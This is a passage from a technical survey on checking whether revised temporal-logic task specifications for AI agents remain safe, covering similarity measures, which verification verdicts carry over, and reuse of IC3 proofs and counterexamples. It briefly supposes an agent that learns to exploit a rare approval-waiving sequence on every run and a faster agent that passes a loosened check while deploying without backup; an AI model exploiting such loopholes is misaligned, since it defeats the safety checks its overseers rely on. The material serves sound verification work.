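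Counting is harder for infinite traces. Carvalho (2025), in *Enhancing LTL Specifications and Solver Reliability through Search Techniques*, counts the lassos of limited size that satisfy a formula (model counting). The similarity of two formulas is the number of lassos satisfying both divided by the number satisfying at least one, which is one minus the Jaccard distance. Because exact counting is slow, Carvalho uses an approximation that counts each sequence of states once if the formula is true for at least one choice of where the loop begins.

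The approximation can change the result considerably. In the earlier example, F G p became G F p, so the service no longer has to stay up for good. Of the lassos with exactly three states, 17 satisfy the new version and seven of those also satisfy the old one, so the distance is 10/17, or 0.59. If we ignore where the loop begins, the counts drop to seven and four, and the distance falls to 3/7, or 0.43.

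A single distance also conceals the direction of the change. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models in terms of their Language*, compare two models of a text editor on 52 test sequences. The models agree on 48 of them, or 92%, but only because both reject most sequences. Of the seven that the reference model accepts, the other accepts just three. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov therefore report two numbers, here with the old version as the reference:

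- Precision is the share of tests accepted by the new version that the old version also accepts.
- Recall is the share of tests accepted by the old version that the new version still accepts.

The text-editor model has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.43, so it is too strict. A loosened task has a recall of 1 and a precision below 1.

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov choose tests with the W-method from software testing, because random walks favour the parts of a model that are easy to reach. Each test leads to a state, tries possible next steps, and ends with a short sequence that helps to identify the state reached. If two deterministic models differ, they disagree on at least one test. For the deployment task, the method gives 43 test traces, counting the empty one. Both versions accept 24, only the new version accepts eight, and both reject 11. The precision is 0.75 and the recall is 1. Over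 all three-step traces, the precision would be 0.71, so scores can be compared only if they come from the same tests.

### Why a small change can do great harm

All these measures give every trace the same weight, but an agent doesn't choose its behaviour by drawing traces at random. Suppose a revision waives approval after one exact sequence of ten steps. If each step records two true-or-false facts, only about one in a million ten-step sequences matches it. An agent that learns it can save time this way may use that sequence on every run.

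Large changes can also be harmless. Suppose the old task also forbids approving and deploying in the same step, and a revision removes that restriction. The number of permitted two-step traces rises from one to seven, a Jaccard distance of 0.86. If the first approval creates a backup, all six new traces are safe. The edit that dropped the ordering requirement has a distance of 0.22 for two-step traces, but both of its new traces are unsafe.

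Carvalho's main example shows that two changes of the same size can do different kinds of harm. A controller for a mine's water pump has two goals: to switch the pump off at the next step when there is methane, which the pump could ignite, and to switch it on when the water is high. The goals conflict when there is methane and the water is high. One repair drops the high-water goal whenever there is methane, so the pump stays off and the mine may flood. The other drops the methane goal whenever the water is high, so the pump runs and the mine may explode.

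Swapping "methane" with "high water" and "on" with "off" turns one repair into the other and leaves the original pair of goals unchanged. Both repairs therefore permit the same number of new traces at every length, if we ignore a separate rule about how fast pumping lowers the water. The counts can't help an engineer choose between the repairs, but comparing one new trace from each can show how they differ. Both traces have methane and high water at the first step, but at the second step the pump is on in one and off in the other.

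## Deciding which earlier verification results still hold

Once a comparison has classified a revision as loosened, tightened or incomparable, some earlier verdicts apply to the new task without another run, while others need a small check or a full one. How much rechecking a verdict needs depends on whether it was for the permission question (are all feasible traces that the task permits safe?) or the conformance question (does this agent satisfy the task?).

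### Verdicts that carry over without a new run

If the environment model, the safety invariant and the agent have not changed, four verdicts carry over:

| Question | Old verdict | Carries over if the task is | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Safe | tightened | The new task permits only traces that the old proof covered. |
| Permission | Unsafe | loosened | The new task still permits the old counterexample. |
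| Conformance | Satisfied | loosened | The old task permitted everything the agent does, and so does the new one. |
| Conformance | Violated | tightened | The new task still forbids the trace that broke the old one. |

The directions reverse because the task is on opposite sides of the inclusion in the two questions. In the permission question, L(E) ∩ L(task) ⊆ S, the task is on the left, so the inclusion still holds when traces are removed from the task. In the conformance question, L(M) ⊆ L(task), it is on the right, so adding traces preserves the inclusion. Andrew (2025), in *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications*, states the logical rule behind this: strengthening the "if" part of an implication weakens the whole. The permission claim is that if a feasible trace satisfies the task, it is safe. Tightening the task strengthens the "if" part, so the old proof already establishes the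 resulting weaker claim.

An edit to the safety invariant follows the same pattern as conformance, because the invariant is on the right-hand side. A "safe" verdict still holds if the invariant is loosened, and an "unsafe" verdict still holds if it is tightened.

All four verdicts carry over if the original and revised tasks are equivalent, but none is guaranteed to if they are incomparable. The permission question depends only on feasible traces, so a "safe" verdict on it also carries over when the revision is a tightening only over the traces feasible in the agent's environment. F a ∧ F d ∧ G ¬(a ∧ d) is such a revision on the locked platform.

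### How a loosened task can look safe

Suppose again that the first approval creates the backup, so the old deployment task, (¬d U a) ∧ F d, is safe. The team's agent satisfies this task by waiting for approval and then deploying. If an editor changes the task to F a ∧ F d, the "satisfied" verdict still holds. But if the release notes list "task satisfied" next to the old "task safe", readers will wrongly conclude that any agent satisfying the new task is safe.

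Later the team trains a faster agent that deploys at the first step and gets approval at the second. It passes the conformance check because {d};{a} satisfies the new task, but it deploys without a backup on every run. The team had wrongly applied the conformance rule, that a good verdict still holds after the task is loosened, to the permission question.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show the same gap in the permissions of language-model agents. Their checker certifies that a revised permission list still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. On 51 revisions they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserve the old sequences and none of the 30 that lose some. In one application, raising the quota for sending a report from one to two preserves every old sequence, so the revision passes, but the agent can now send the report twice.

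Another of their examples shows why nobody should guess from a revision's text whether it loosens or tightens the permissions. An agent may delete B once under its first permission and A once under its second, and each call uses up the first remaining permission that matches. An editor widens the first permission to also cover A. The agent can now delete A twice, but it can no longer delete A and then B, because deleting A uses up the only permission that covers B. The two lists are therefore incomparable, even though the edit only widened a permission.

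### What to do in the remaining cases

| Question | Old verdict | Revision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Safe | loosened or incomparable | Check new minus old against the invariant. |
| Permission | Unsafe | tightened or incomparable | Replay the old counterexample on the new task. |
| Conformance | Satisfied | tightened or incomparable | Check whether the agent can produce a trace in old minus new. |
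| Conformance | Violated | loosened or incomparable | Replay the agent's forbidden trace on the new task. |

A replay only evaluates one trace, so it takes almost no time. Suppose a team starts from the unsafe task F a ∧ F d, with the counterexample {d};{a,b}. If the team adds only G ¬(a ∧ d), the counterexample still satisfies the task, so the task is still unsafe. If the team restores ¬d U a, the new task forbids that trace, but other unsafe traces may remain. The team has no old proof to build on, so it needs a full check.

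When an agent satisfied the old task, it's enough to check old minus new, but the exact difference may not be the easiest set to check. Duret-Lutz, Poitrenaud and Thierry-Mieg (2025), in *Simplifying LTL Model Checking Given Prior Knowledge*, consider a system that is already known to satisfy a formula K. To find out whether it also satisfies φ, a model checker can search for any set of traces B with

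L(¬φ) ∩ L(K) ⊆ L(B) ⊆ L(¬φ) ∪ (complement of L(K)).

With the old task as K and the new one as φ, the smallest choice of B is exactly old minus new. A larger B may include traces that the old task forbids, since the agent never produces them. For example, suppose the revision adds G ¬(a ∧ d) to the original deployment task. The new task needs a four-state DFA, but B can be F (a ∧ d), which needs only two states. The check then simply asks whether the agent ever gets approval and deploys in the same step. (Duret-Lutz and colleagues state the result for infinite traces, but the argument uses only sets and works for finite ones too.)

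They tested their method on 97,950 problems with randomly generated formulas and simple known facts, such as a variable that never changes. About 52% of the problems needed no model checker, and simplifying a formula took 35.6 milliseconds on average, not counting the time to collect the facts. On the rest, using the smallest B increased the average automaton size from 3.7 to 5.3 states, while a method that looked for a simpler B reduced it to 3.1. The known facts were not earlier versions of the formulas, so the 52% figure can't be used to predict results for revised tasks.

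### Comparing specifications clause by clause

Many tasks are conjunctions, and an agent satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies every clause. If the agent satisfied the old task, we need to check only the clauses of the revised task that the old task doesn't imply. For example, when a revision changes F a ∧ F d to (¬d U a) ∧ F d, the result for F d still holds and only ¬d U a needs checking.

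The implication test should use the whole old task, not just the clause that looks most similar. For example, (¬d U a) ∧ F d implies F (a ∧ F d), which requires an approval with a deployment at the same step or later. Neither clause alone implies this, because the trace {a} satisfies the first without any deployment and the trace {d} satisfies the second without any approval.

Yang, Khurshid and colleagues (2014), in *Property Differencing for Incremental Checking*, built a tool called iProperty on this idea. It handles Java assertions, which are conditions that must hold when a program reaches a certain line, and not temporal formulas. They define the logical difference between a new assertion and an old one as the set of clauses in the new assertion that the old one does not imply. If the program itself has not changed, the tool works as follows:

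1. It matches each new assertion with its old counterpart. If there is none, or its result is unknown, all the new clauses need checking.
2. If the old assertion held, only the logical difference needs checking. If the difference is empty, the new assertion holds too.
3. If the old assertion failed and the new one differs from it, all the new clauses need checking.
4. It reruns the inputs that broke old assertions, to see whether they also break new ones whose result is still unknown.
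5. It checks whatever is left by symbolic execution, which follows a program's paths with symbols in place of input values and asks a solver which paths are possible.

In the worked example, a method returns the middle one of three numbers. Its first version has four assertions. The revision keeps two, changes "≤" to "<" in the other two, and adds four more. Checking all eight takes 300 solver calls. iProperty needs 156 calls, 18 for each changed assertion, to show that the old version implies the new one, and 120 for the four additions.

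The published pseudocode gets one case wrong. It keeps a "failed" verdict whenever the old assertion implies the new one, but a program can violate an assertion and still satisfy a weaker one. The new assertion must instead imply the old one, as one of the paper's lemmas states. In another of the paper's examples, a program classifies triangles. The assertion that three equal sides make an equilateral triangle fails when the sides are zero, so a revision adds the condition that they are positive. The new assertion holds, but the pseudocode would mark it as failed. Replaying the input that violated the old assertion would have avoided this false alarm.

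For two revisions of the triangle program's assertions, iProperty reduced solver calls by 96% and 73%. The reduction was between 0% and 94% on three data-structure programs and between 5% and 74% on three others. On one of these, a full check had not finished after eight hours, while iProperty took just over four. In the other six programs, though, each version kept all the earlier assertions and added new ones, so the reductions came from skipping unchanged assertions, which a text comparison could also have found.

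The permission question can't be checked one clause at a time, because each clause may permit unsafe traces even if the whole task does not. It therefore helps to know which clauses the old "safe" verdict depended on. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes how to extract a core from a proof, meaning a set of the model's constraints that is enough to establish the property. Ghassabani et al. prove that adding constraints to a core never invalidates the result. The same reasoning applies to tasks, so a new task that still implies every clause in the core is still safe.

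In the deployment example, the core is the single clause ¬d U a. If a revision replaces F d with "eventually run a test", the two tasks are incomparable, but the "safe" verdict still carries over because the core is unchanged. Revising the task to F a ∧ F d weakens the core clause, so the verdict doesn't carry over.

For LTLf, a program can find the core by looking for a contradiction, since a task is safe when no trace satisfies the environment's rules, the task and the negated invariant together. Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas*, present a method that lists every minimal set of contradictory formulas. One such set here is

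¬d U a, G (a → G b), F (d ∧ ¬b).

The middle formula is the environment rule that a backup exists from each approval onward, and the last is the negated invariant. The rule that no backup exists before the first approval is not among the formulas, so the "safe" verdict would still hold if that rule changed too.

### Many properties and many models

A team may have dozens of requirements and many versions of an agent or its environment. D3, an algorithm that Dureja and Rozier published in 2018, looks for relationships among the requirements and among the versions. *Scalable Verification of Designs with Multiple Properties* (Dureja and Rozier, 2019) gives an overview of how D3 handles properties. For every pair of LTL properties, D3 tests whether the truth or falsity of one determines that of the other, and it stores the results in a table. After each run of the model checker, it looks up which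 other verdicts follow, and it can choose the property with the most dependents to check next.

D3 also skips models that differ only in ways that can't affect the result. For example, if an agent's email tool is switched off, the tool's limit on attachment size has no effect, so one check covers every value of the limit.

The main test used 191 properties and 1,620 models of possible designs for NASA's air traffic control system. D3 reduced the number of models to 1,028 and checked a median of 129 properties on each. This made the whole job 4.0 times faster than checking every property on every model. The largest speed-up in any of the job's five phases was 9.4 times.

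Finding the dependencies between properties took about three hours, and D3 was faster than separate checks only with about 120 or more models. On seven models of an aircraft's wheel brakes, with about 200 properties each, this step took about 50 minutes per model, much longer than checking the properties directly. The 2019 overview reports a better result for the brake designs. Finding the dependencies among 220 properties took a few minutes, and the model checker then had to run on fewer than 10% of them.

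A rough calculation shows when such tests are worthwhile. Suppose an implication test takes time *t*, a direct check takes time *c*, and the implication holds with probability *p*. One test can serve *N* agents or environments, so it saves time on average if

*t* < *N* × *p* × *c*.

If testing an implication takes ten minutes, checking a model takes one minute, and half the implications hold, testing saves time on average only with more than 20 models. Yang and colleagues' implication tests needed at most 8.3% of the solver calls of a direct check, so they could be worthwhile even for one program. But those tests only compare conditions at a single line of code. For LTLf, testing an implication is PSPACE-complete and can be slow for long formulas with many facts. If the agent is a small workflow graph, rerunning every check is probably quicker.

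Testing all pairs of 220 properties takes 96,360 tests, since there are 24,090 pairs and four possible implications for each. Reviewing one revision takes far fewer, because each changed clause needs only one test against the old task.

Checks of different properties can also share work when no property implies another. *MPBMC* (Guha Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to group properties that depend on similar parts of a circuit, then checks each group together. Facts the solver derives while checking one property can then help it check the others. Checking random groups can be slower than checking each property separately, because the solver accumulates facts that are useless for most of the group.

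On ten circuits, grouping let the model checker search 14% to 430% deeper on average in the same time. These averages include only the properties that improved, 43 of 116 in one circuit. The searches stopped at a limited depth without finding a violation, so they rule out short counterexamples but do not prove that the properties always hold.

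## Reusing a stored proof or counterexample

If the earlier verdict doesn't show whether the revised task is safe, the team needs to run the model checker again, but the new run can start from the previous run's results. A "safe" verdict often comes with a proof and an "unsafe" one with a counterexample, and much of either may still be valid after a small revision.

### What a safety proof contains

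The old deployment task is safe in the environment where the first approval creates a backup. A model checker can prove this by running the environment in step with the task's DFA, which has the states "waiting", "approved", "done" and "failed". The checker also adds a flag, *violated*, which becomes true at the first deployment without a backup and stays true. A state is bad if the DFA is in "done" and *violated* is true, because an agent that stops there has completed the task unsafely. Let P be the condition that a state is not bad. The task is safe exactly when P holds in every reachable state. *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, by Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues, shows that every LTLf model-checking problem reduces to checking whether a condition holds in every reachable state.

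One might try to prove P by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. But if the DFA is in "approved" and there is no backup, P holds, and the step {d} then leads to a bad state. The system never reaches that combination, but P alone doesn't rule it out. The proof needs a stronger condition, an inductive invariant Inv that meets three requirements:

1. Inv holds in every initial state.
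2. Every transition from a state where Inv holds leads to a state where it holds again.
3. P holds wherever Inv does.

Here a suitable Inv is that a backup exists whenever the DFA is in "approved" or "done", and that *violated* is true only in "failed". Eight of the 16 combinations of DFA state, backup and flag satisfy this condition, but the system can reach only five. Including some unreachable states does no harm, and it often makes an invariant much shorter than an exact description of the reachable states.

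### How IC3 finds an invariant

IC3, also called property directed reachability (PDR), automatically builds such invariants from clauses. In this section, "clause" means an "or" of simple conditions on a state, such as "not approved, or a backup exists", rather than a part of the task formula. IC3 uses a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist.

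Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, explains the algorithm, which Bradley also invented, in terms of a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. Each frame is a set of clauses and so describes a set of states. F₀ describes the initial states, and Fᵢ includes every state that the system can reach in at most *i* steps, perhaps along with others. Each frame's states also belong to the next frame, every transition from Fᵢ leads into Fᵢ₊₁, and P holds throughout all the frames up to Fₖ. The algorithm works as follows:

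1. The solver looks for a transition from Fₖ to a bad state.
2. If it finds one, the state where the transition starts is a counterexample to induction. IC3 looks for a clause that excludes this state and that no step from the frame before can break. It drops as many conditions from the clause as it can, so that the clause excludes many similar states too.
3. If a predecessor of the state stands in the way, IC3 tries to exclude the predecessor first. If the chain of predecessors reaches an initial state, P fails and the chain is a real counterexample.
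4. Once no transition from Fₖ leads to a bad state, IC3 adds a frame and copies each clause forward wherever it still holds. If two neighbouring frames become equal, no transition leaves the set they describe, so they form an inductive invariant.

On the deployment example, one possible run learns four clauses:

| State that blocks the proof | How it leads to a bad state | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|
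| approved, no backup | {d} completes the task without a backup | not approved, or backup exists |
| done, no backup | another {d} deploys without a backup | not done, or backup exists |
| waiting, already violated | {a,d} completes the task | not waiting, or not violated |
| approved, already violated | {d} completes the task | not approved, or not violated |

If the solver returns the last state before it returns the third, IC3 can exclude the last state for the first step but not for later ones, because {a} leads to it from "waiting, already violated". IC3 then has to exclude that predecessor as well. Every step preserves the four clauses together with P, so F₁ and F₂ become equal and the run ends. The two clauses about backups amount to "approval seen implies backup exists". The other two, together with P, confine violations to "failed".

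### Rechecking a stored proof

In *Incremental Formal Verification of Hardware*, Chockler, Ivrii and colleagues (2011) save the invariant's clauses in a file after a successful run. To recheck the proof on a new version of the system, they make three solver calls, one for each requirement on an inductive invariant. If all three succeed, the new version is safe and no search is needed. The calls don't depend on how IC3 found the clauses, so they can also independently check the original proof, a use discussed in a later section.

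If the invariant fails, some of its clauses may still be useful. Testing them one at a time would discard too many, because clauses can depend on each other. In one of Bradley's examples, *x* and *y* both start at 1, and each step replaces both with their sum. Neither "*x* ≥ 0" nor "*y* ≥ 1" is inductive alone, since the other number might be very negative, but their conjunction is inductive.

Chockler and colleagues therefore start with all the clauses and remove only those that fail:

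1. Remove every clause that some initial state violates.
2. Ask the solver for a transition from a state that satisfies all the remaining clauses to one that violates at least one of them.
3. If there is such a transition, remove the clauses it violates and repeat the previous step.
4. If there is none, the remaining clauses are inductive.

This "invariant finder" returns the largest inductive subset of the clauses. Let G be any inductive subset. Every initial state satisfies G, so the procedure starts with all of G. While all of G remains, each transition the solver returns starts in a state that satisfies G and therefore ends in one too, so the procedure never removes a clause of G. Each round removes at least one clause, and in practice often many.

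The clauses can come from anywhere. A wrong one costs time, but the procedure removes it before it can affect the verdict.

Suppose that approvals stop creating backups. From "waiting", {a} now leads to "approved" without a backup, and {a,d} leads to "done" without a backup and with a violation. The invariant finder removes P and the two clauses about backups, but keeps the two clauses that rule out violations in "waiting" and "approved". IC3 starts from the clauses that were kept and finds the one-step counterexample {a,d}.

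### Replaying a stored counterexample

After an unsuccessful run, Chockler and colleagues store the counterexample as a sequence of partial states. Each partial state fixes only some of the variables, so it represents a set of states. For the task F a ∧ F d, the sequence might be "neither approval nor deployment", then "deployment only, violated", then "both, violated". If a later environment model adds a variable for who gave the approval, the stored states don't fix its value, so the solver can assign any value that works.

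The method replays a counterexample of *k* steps with *k* + 1 solver calls. The solver searches for complete states that match the stored partial states and form a path from an initial state to a bad state under the new version's transitions. A counterexample can remain valid across more revisions if its stored states fix fewer variables, so Chockler and colleagues use an extra solver call to make the partial states about 30% smaller.

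The method also saves the clauses from all frames of the unsuccessful run, which may still help if the replay fails. In that case, it runs the invariant finder on them and gives the result to IC3 as a starting point.

### How much time reuse saves

Chockler and colleagues tested the method on 721 benchmarks from a 2010 hardware-verification competition. They simulated small revisions by giving each logic gate a 1% chance of a random change. They also used two versions of a real IBM design, each with 17 temporal properties. One version accepts requests from a single thread and the other accepts them from eight.

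| System checked | Stored result used | Seconds without reuse | Seconds with reuse | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 721 benchmarks | same design | 30,597 | 403 | 76 |
| 721 benchmarks | mutant | 30,597 | 10,071 | 3.0 |
| 721 mutants | original | 50,294 | 37,348 | 1.35 |
| IBM, one thread | same design | 36,605 | 1,238 | 30 |
| IBM, eight threads | same design | 54,160 | 883 | 61 |
| IBM, one thread | eight threads | 36,605 | 11,710 | 3.1 |
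| IBM, eight threads | one thread | 54,160 | 24,447 | 2.2 |

The unchanged designs stand in for revisions that don't affect the property. Their speed-ups came mostly from hard problems, with a median of only 1.2 over all the benchmarks but 277 over those that originally took more than a minute. For mutants checked after their originals, the median speed-up was 3.0 but the overall speed-up was only 1.35, so the hard cases gained little. Chockler and colleagues suspect that random changes produce unnatural problems that solvers handle badly.

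The IBM totals also hide large differences between properties. When the one-thread version reused results from the eight-thread version, 11 of the 17 properties took longer than before. One went from 8 seconds to 174, and another from 77 to 863. More than half of the total saving came from a single property, whose time fell from 13,823 seconds to 2. When the eight-thread version reused results from the one-thread version, only one property became slower, by a second. A team with spare processors could run the check with and without reuse in parallel and take whichever result comes first.

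All these experiments changed the design but not the properties. The method also accepts a changed property, which is the case most like a revised task, but the experiments don't show how well it works then.

### Repairing clauses instead of removing them

Dureja and Rozier, in *Incremental design-space model checking via reusable reachable state approximations*, try to save clauses that the invariant finder would remove. Their algorithm, FuseIC3, stores all the frames of the previous run. It first tries the old invariant and the old counterexample. If neither works, it starts IC3, and whenever the run needs a new frame, it takes the corresponding old one and repairs it:

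1. It finds the clauses that would exclude a state the new system can reach in one step from the current frame.
2. It weakens each of these clauses by adding conditions that are true in such states, until the clause no longer excludes any of them. It picks the conditions at random, and drops the clause if it runs out of them.
3. It removes any added conditions that turn out to be unnecessary.

Suppose the environment model records whether an approval was an emergency approval, and a revision stops emergency approvals from creating backups. The clause "not approved, or backup exists" no longer always holds. The invariant finder would remove it, but FuseIC3 can weaken it to "not approved, or backup exists, or emergency approval". The new run can then still use the fact that ordinary approvals create backups.

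The main test used the 1,620 air traffic control models from the D3 experiments and 34 safety properties. FuseIC3 was on average 5.48 times faster than checking each model separately, but a few properties with very large speed-ups raise that average, and the median was 1.75. The total time for all 34 properties fell by only about a third, from 2,503 minutes to 1,684. For six properties that were trivially true or false, ordinary IC3 was faster. Checking similar models one after another raised the median speed-up to 2.23, though finding a good order took about half an hour.

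Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a revised specification, because it kept each model fixed and varied the property. It used the seven wheel-brake designs, with about 250 safety properties each. Checking each property separately took 90.7 minutes in total, and FuseIC3 took 84.7. Dureja and Rozier's own implementation of the method of Chockler and colleagues took 97.3 minutes, longer than checking without reuse. Combining similar properties into one check reduced FuseIC3's time to 34.6 minutes, but mainly because it needed fewer runs.

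There is no logical obstacle to reuse in this setting. Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)*, point out that the clauses IC3 adds to prove one property can help prove any other, provided the initial states and transitions are the same, because an inductive invariant holds in every reachable state whichever property is being checked. However, the wheel-brake results suggest that the facts needed for one property are often of little use for another. Successive versions of a task are probably more alike than 250 different brake requirements, so they may benefit more from reuse.

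### Revisions that only remove or only add transitions

If a revision only adds to a system or only removes from it, we can tell in advance which frames remain valid. Blankestijn and Laarman (2023), in *Incremental Property Directed Reachability*, call a system constrained if it has lost transitions or initial states and gained none, and relaxed if it has gained some and lost none.

If the revision constrains the system, every old frame Fᵢ still includes all states reachable in *i* steps, because no new states have become reachable. The new run keeps all the frames and continues from the last one. If the revision relaxes the system, the old frames may miss states that have become reachable, so the new run starts again from the initial states. It copies an old clause into a new frame only if every initial state satisfies the clause and no step from the previous frame leads to a state that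 violates it.

A safe system needs a new run only if the revision relaxes the specification, and an unsafe system only if the revision constrains it. These are the same two cases in which permission verdicts don't carry over automatically.

Blankestijn and Laarman tested relaxing on Peterson's protocol, which prevents processes from using a shared resource at the same time. They gradually raised the number of times control could switch between processes. Reuse made the checks almost four times faster for two processes and about 1.7 times faster for three or four.

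Results were less consistent on 14 circuit puzzles, where the aim is to find the least memory that a computation needs. Constraining, which lowers the memory limit step by step, was faster than the same program without reuse on 11 puzzles and slower on three, including one where it took 111 seconds instead of 20. Relaxing was faster on seven and slower on seven. On one circuit, it copied over 60% of the clauses from one run to the next and still took 211 seconds instead of 152, so the share of clauses that survive does not reliably predict the time saved. The choice of software can matter more than reuse. In the constraining test, the program without reuse took more than five minutes on five circuits, and SPACER, an established PDR program that also ran without reuse, was faster on all five.

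Some edits to a task can fit this scheme. If a team adds G ¬(a ∧ d) to the deployment task, no trace with an approval and a deployment in the same step can satisfy the new version. For the permission question, the team can therefore keep the old automaton and delete every {a,d} transition, which makes the new system a constrained version of the old one. Sending those transitions to "failed" instead would add new ones, so the system would be neither constrained nor relaxed. Replacing (¬d U a) ∧ F d with F a ∧ F d does not fit the scheme, because the new automaton has different states. The new task is looser, but the new system is not a relaxed version of the old one in this sense.

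### When the task itself changes

The model checker examines the task's automaton as part of the system, so revising the task changes the transitions even if the environment stays the same. The old invariant refers to states, such as "approved", that may no longer exist. The simplest remedy is to keep the old automaton and run the new one beside it.

Let the environment have the initial condition I_E and the transition relation T_E, and let the two automata have I_old, T_old, I_new and T_new. Bombardelli and colleagues define the product of two transition systems by joining their initial conditions with "and", and their transition relations in the same way. If Inv is an inductive invariant for the environment and the old automaton, then

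I_E ∧ I_old → Inv

Inv ∧ T_E ∧ T_old → Inv′,

where Inv′ means that Inv holds after the step. An implication remains true when its "if" part gains another condition. Therefore

I_E ∧ I_old ∧ I_new → Inv

Inv ∧ T_E ∧ T_old ∧ T_new → Inv′.

So Inv is also inductive in the product of the environment and both automata, and showing this requires no solver call. In the example, "approval seen implies backup exists" and "violations occur only in 'failed'" both remain true whatever the new task is. The same argument works for the conformance question, with the agent in place of the environment.

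The proof above doesn't require that the automata only observe, but a verdict about the three-part product applies to the new task only if adding the old automaton removes none of the environment's behaviour. The old automaton must therefore have a transition for every possible step. If the state "failed" is missing, the trace {d};{a} disappears and the model checker wrongly reports that the new task is safe. The same happens if the old automaton belongs to a monitor that blocks forbidden calls, because that monitor would be gone after the revision. The new automaton must not influence the environment either. If the platform unlocks commands according to the task's state, a new task changes T_E, and the old invariant needs rechecking.

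The transferred invariant also narrows the remaining search. Any violation puts the old DFA in "failed", so the old task forbids every unsafe trace of the new task. For F a ∧ F d, the search soon reaches the combination "failed, both, violated" through {d};{a}. If the revision is instead (¬d U a) ∧ F t, where *t* means that a test runs, the solver only has to prove that the new DFA has failed whenever the old one has. This involves two small automata, so the proof does not need the environment, whatever its size.

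Keeping the old automaton adds only two Boolean variables, enough to encode its four states, but old automata would accumulate over many revisions. The alternative is to translate the old clauses into the new automaton's states and test them with the invariant finder. For F a ∧ F d, one could replace "waiting" with "neither", "approved" with "approval only" and "done" with "both". The four learned clauses survive, including the two that amount to "approval seen implies backup exists". Only the translation of P fails, because {a} leads from "deployment only, violated" to "both, violated". IC3 then starts with four true clauses and only has to find the counterexample.

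Hardware tools already load clauses from other sources in this way. *AutoINV* (2026) takes them from the proofs of helper properties. In *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026), a language model proposes them. For one program it suggested that *y* always equals *x* + 2, which became part of the proof, while PDR's normal steps filtered out suggestions that failed its checks. *LeGend* (2026) warns that loading clauses helps only if the clauses are good. Clauses from the previous version of the same task are promising because they were already sufficient for one proof.

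A team can also try to work out which proofs a change affects. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) describes a system that records which definitions, assumptions and other proofs each proof depends on. After a change, it rechecks only the parts that depend on what changed. A theorem guarantees that the proofs the system keeps are still valid if the record is complete. If someone forgets to record that the deployment proof relies on approvals creating backups, the system will keep the proof even after approvals stop creating them. The three solver calls would expose the mistake if the environment model is up to date.

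### Proofs that something keeps happening

Over infinite traces, the deployment question still reduces to whether the system can reach a bad state, because an agent can complete the task and break the safety invariant within finitely many steps. Bombardelli and colleagues note that such a reduction needs an environment without dead ends. Otherwise, the search might report a finite prefix that no infinite trace contains.

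Liveness properties need more than this. Suppose a task requires F G p, meaning that a server eventually stays up for good. A counterexample is a trace on which it goes down infinitely often, and no single state is bad. Bombardelli and colleagues describe several ways to use a safety checker for such questions:

- **Searching for a loop.** The system gets a second copy of its variables, which saves the state at a guessed moment. A bad state is one where the system has returned to the saved state and the server has been down in between.
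- **Counting.** A counter records how often the server goes down. The checker tries to prove that the counter never exceeds *k*, for larger and larger *k*. In a finite system that satisfies the property, some *k* works.

Both methods produce ordinary inductive invariants, so everything above about rechecking clauses applies. But the variables they add depend on the property, so if a revision changes which events count as failures, clauses about the counter or about what happened inside the loop may become false, while clauses about the environment alone stay true.

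FAIR, an extension of IC3 that Bradley describes, also looks for loops, but it learns one-way barriers. These are conditions that stay true once they become true, so no loop can cross one. A barrier that concerns only the environment likewise remains valid when the task changes, if the automata only observe.

A ranking function is another way to prove liveness. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, use one that assigns a natural number or infinity to each pair of a system state and a state of the Büchi automaton for the negated property. It must satisfy three conditions:

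1. Every initial pair has a finite rank.
2. From a pair with a finite rank, no transition increases the rank.
3. From such a pair, every accepting transition of the automaton lowers the rank.

A natural number can't decrease infinitely often, so no run can take infinitely many accepting transitions, and the system has no trace that violates the property.

Suppose the server can fail at most three times, and each failure lasts one step. The number of failures left, *f*, is then a ranking function for F G p, because it starts at 3, never rises, and falls whenever the server goes down. Now a revision also requires the server to keep writing its log, which stops during a failure and for one step afterwards. The task becomes F G (p ∧ l), where *l* means that the log is working. The old ranking function no longer proves the property, because in the step after a failure the log is still down but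 *f* stays the same. A new one is

2*f* + *r*,

where *r* is 1 just after a failure and 0 otherwise. An ordinary step after a failure lowers *r* from 1 to 0. A new failure lowers *f* by 1 and sets *r* to 1, so the total falls by at least 1. The server or its log can therefore be down in at most six steps, compared with three for the server alone.

The old ranking function still shows that the server fails only finitely often. Like an invariant, it remains valid when a new automaton runs alongside, because every step of the larger product is also a step of the smaller one. But it proves the new task only if every accepting transition of the new automaton coincides with an accepting transition of the old one. That condition fails here, so someone has to extend the function or find another.

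None of the experiments in this section measured how much time a stored liveness proof saves after the task changes. Dureja and Rozier tested only safety properties and left liveness to future work. Even for safety, the wheel-brake experiment compared separate requirements rather than successive versions of one task. A team could measure the benefit on its own revision history by checking each version with and without the stored clauses from the previous version.

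## Comparing specifications that make assumptions about an environment

The tasks so far state only what the agent must do, and a separate model describes its surroundings. But an agent can't make a human approve anything. If approval never comes, no agent can satisfy (¬d U a) ∧ F d. Engineers therefore often write a task as "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the guarantees hold", or A → G for short. For the deployment task, the assumption could be that approval comes eventually:

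F a → ((¬d U a) ∧ F d).

An agent can satisfy this version by waiting for approval and then deploying.

### A stronger assumption makes a looser task

The specification A → G permits every trace on which the assumption A fails. Strengthening A makes it fail on more traces, so the specification permits more of them. The table shows this for two-step traces, with the guarantee G fixed as (¬d U a) ∧ F d.

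| Assumption | Two-step traces permitted |
|---|---|
| none | 7 |
| approval comes eventually | 11 |
| approval comes at the first step | 14 |

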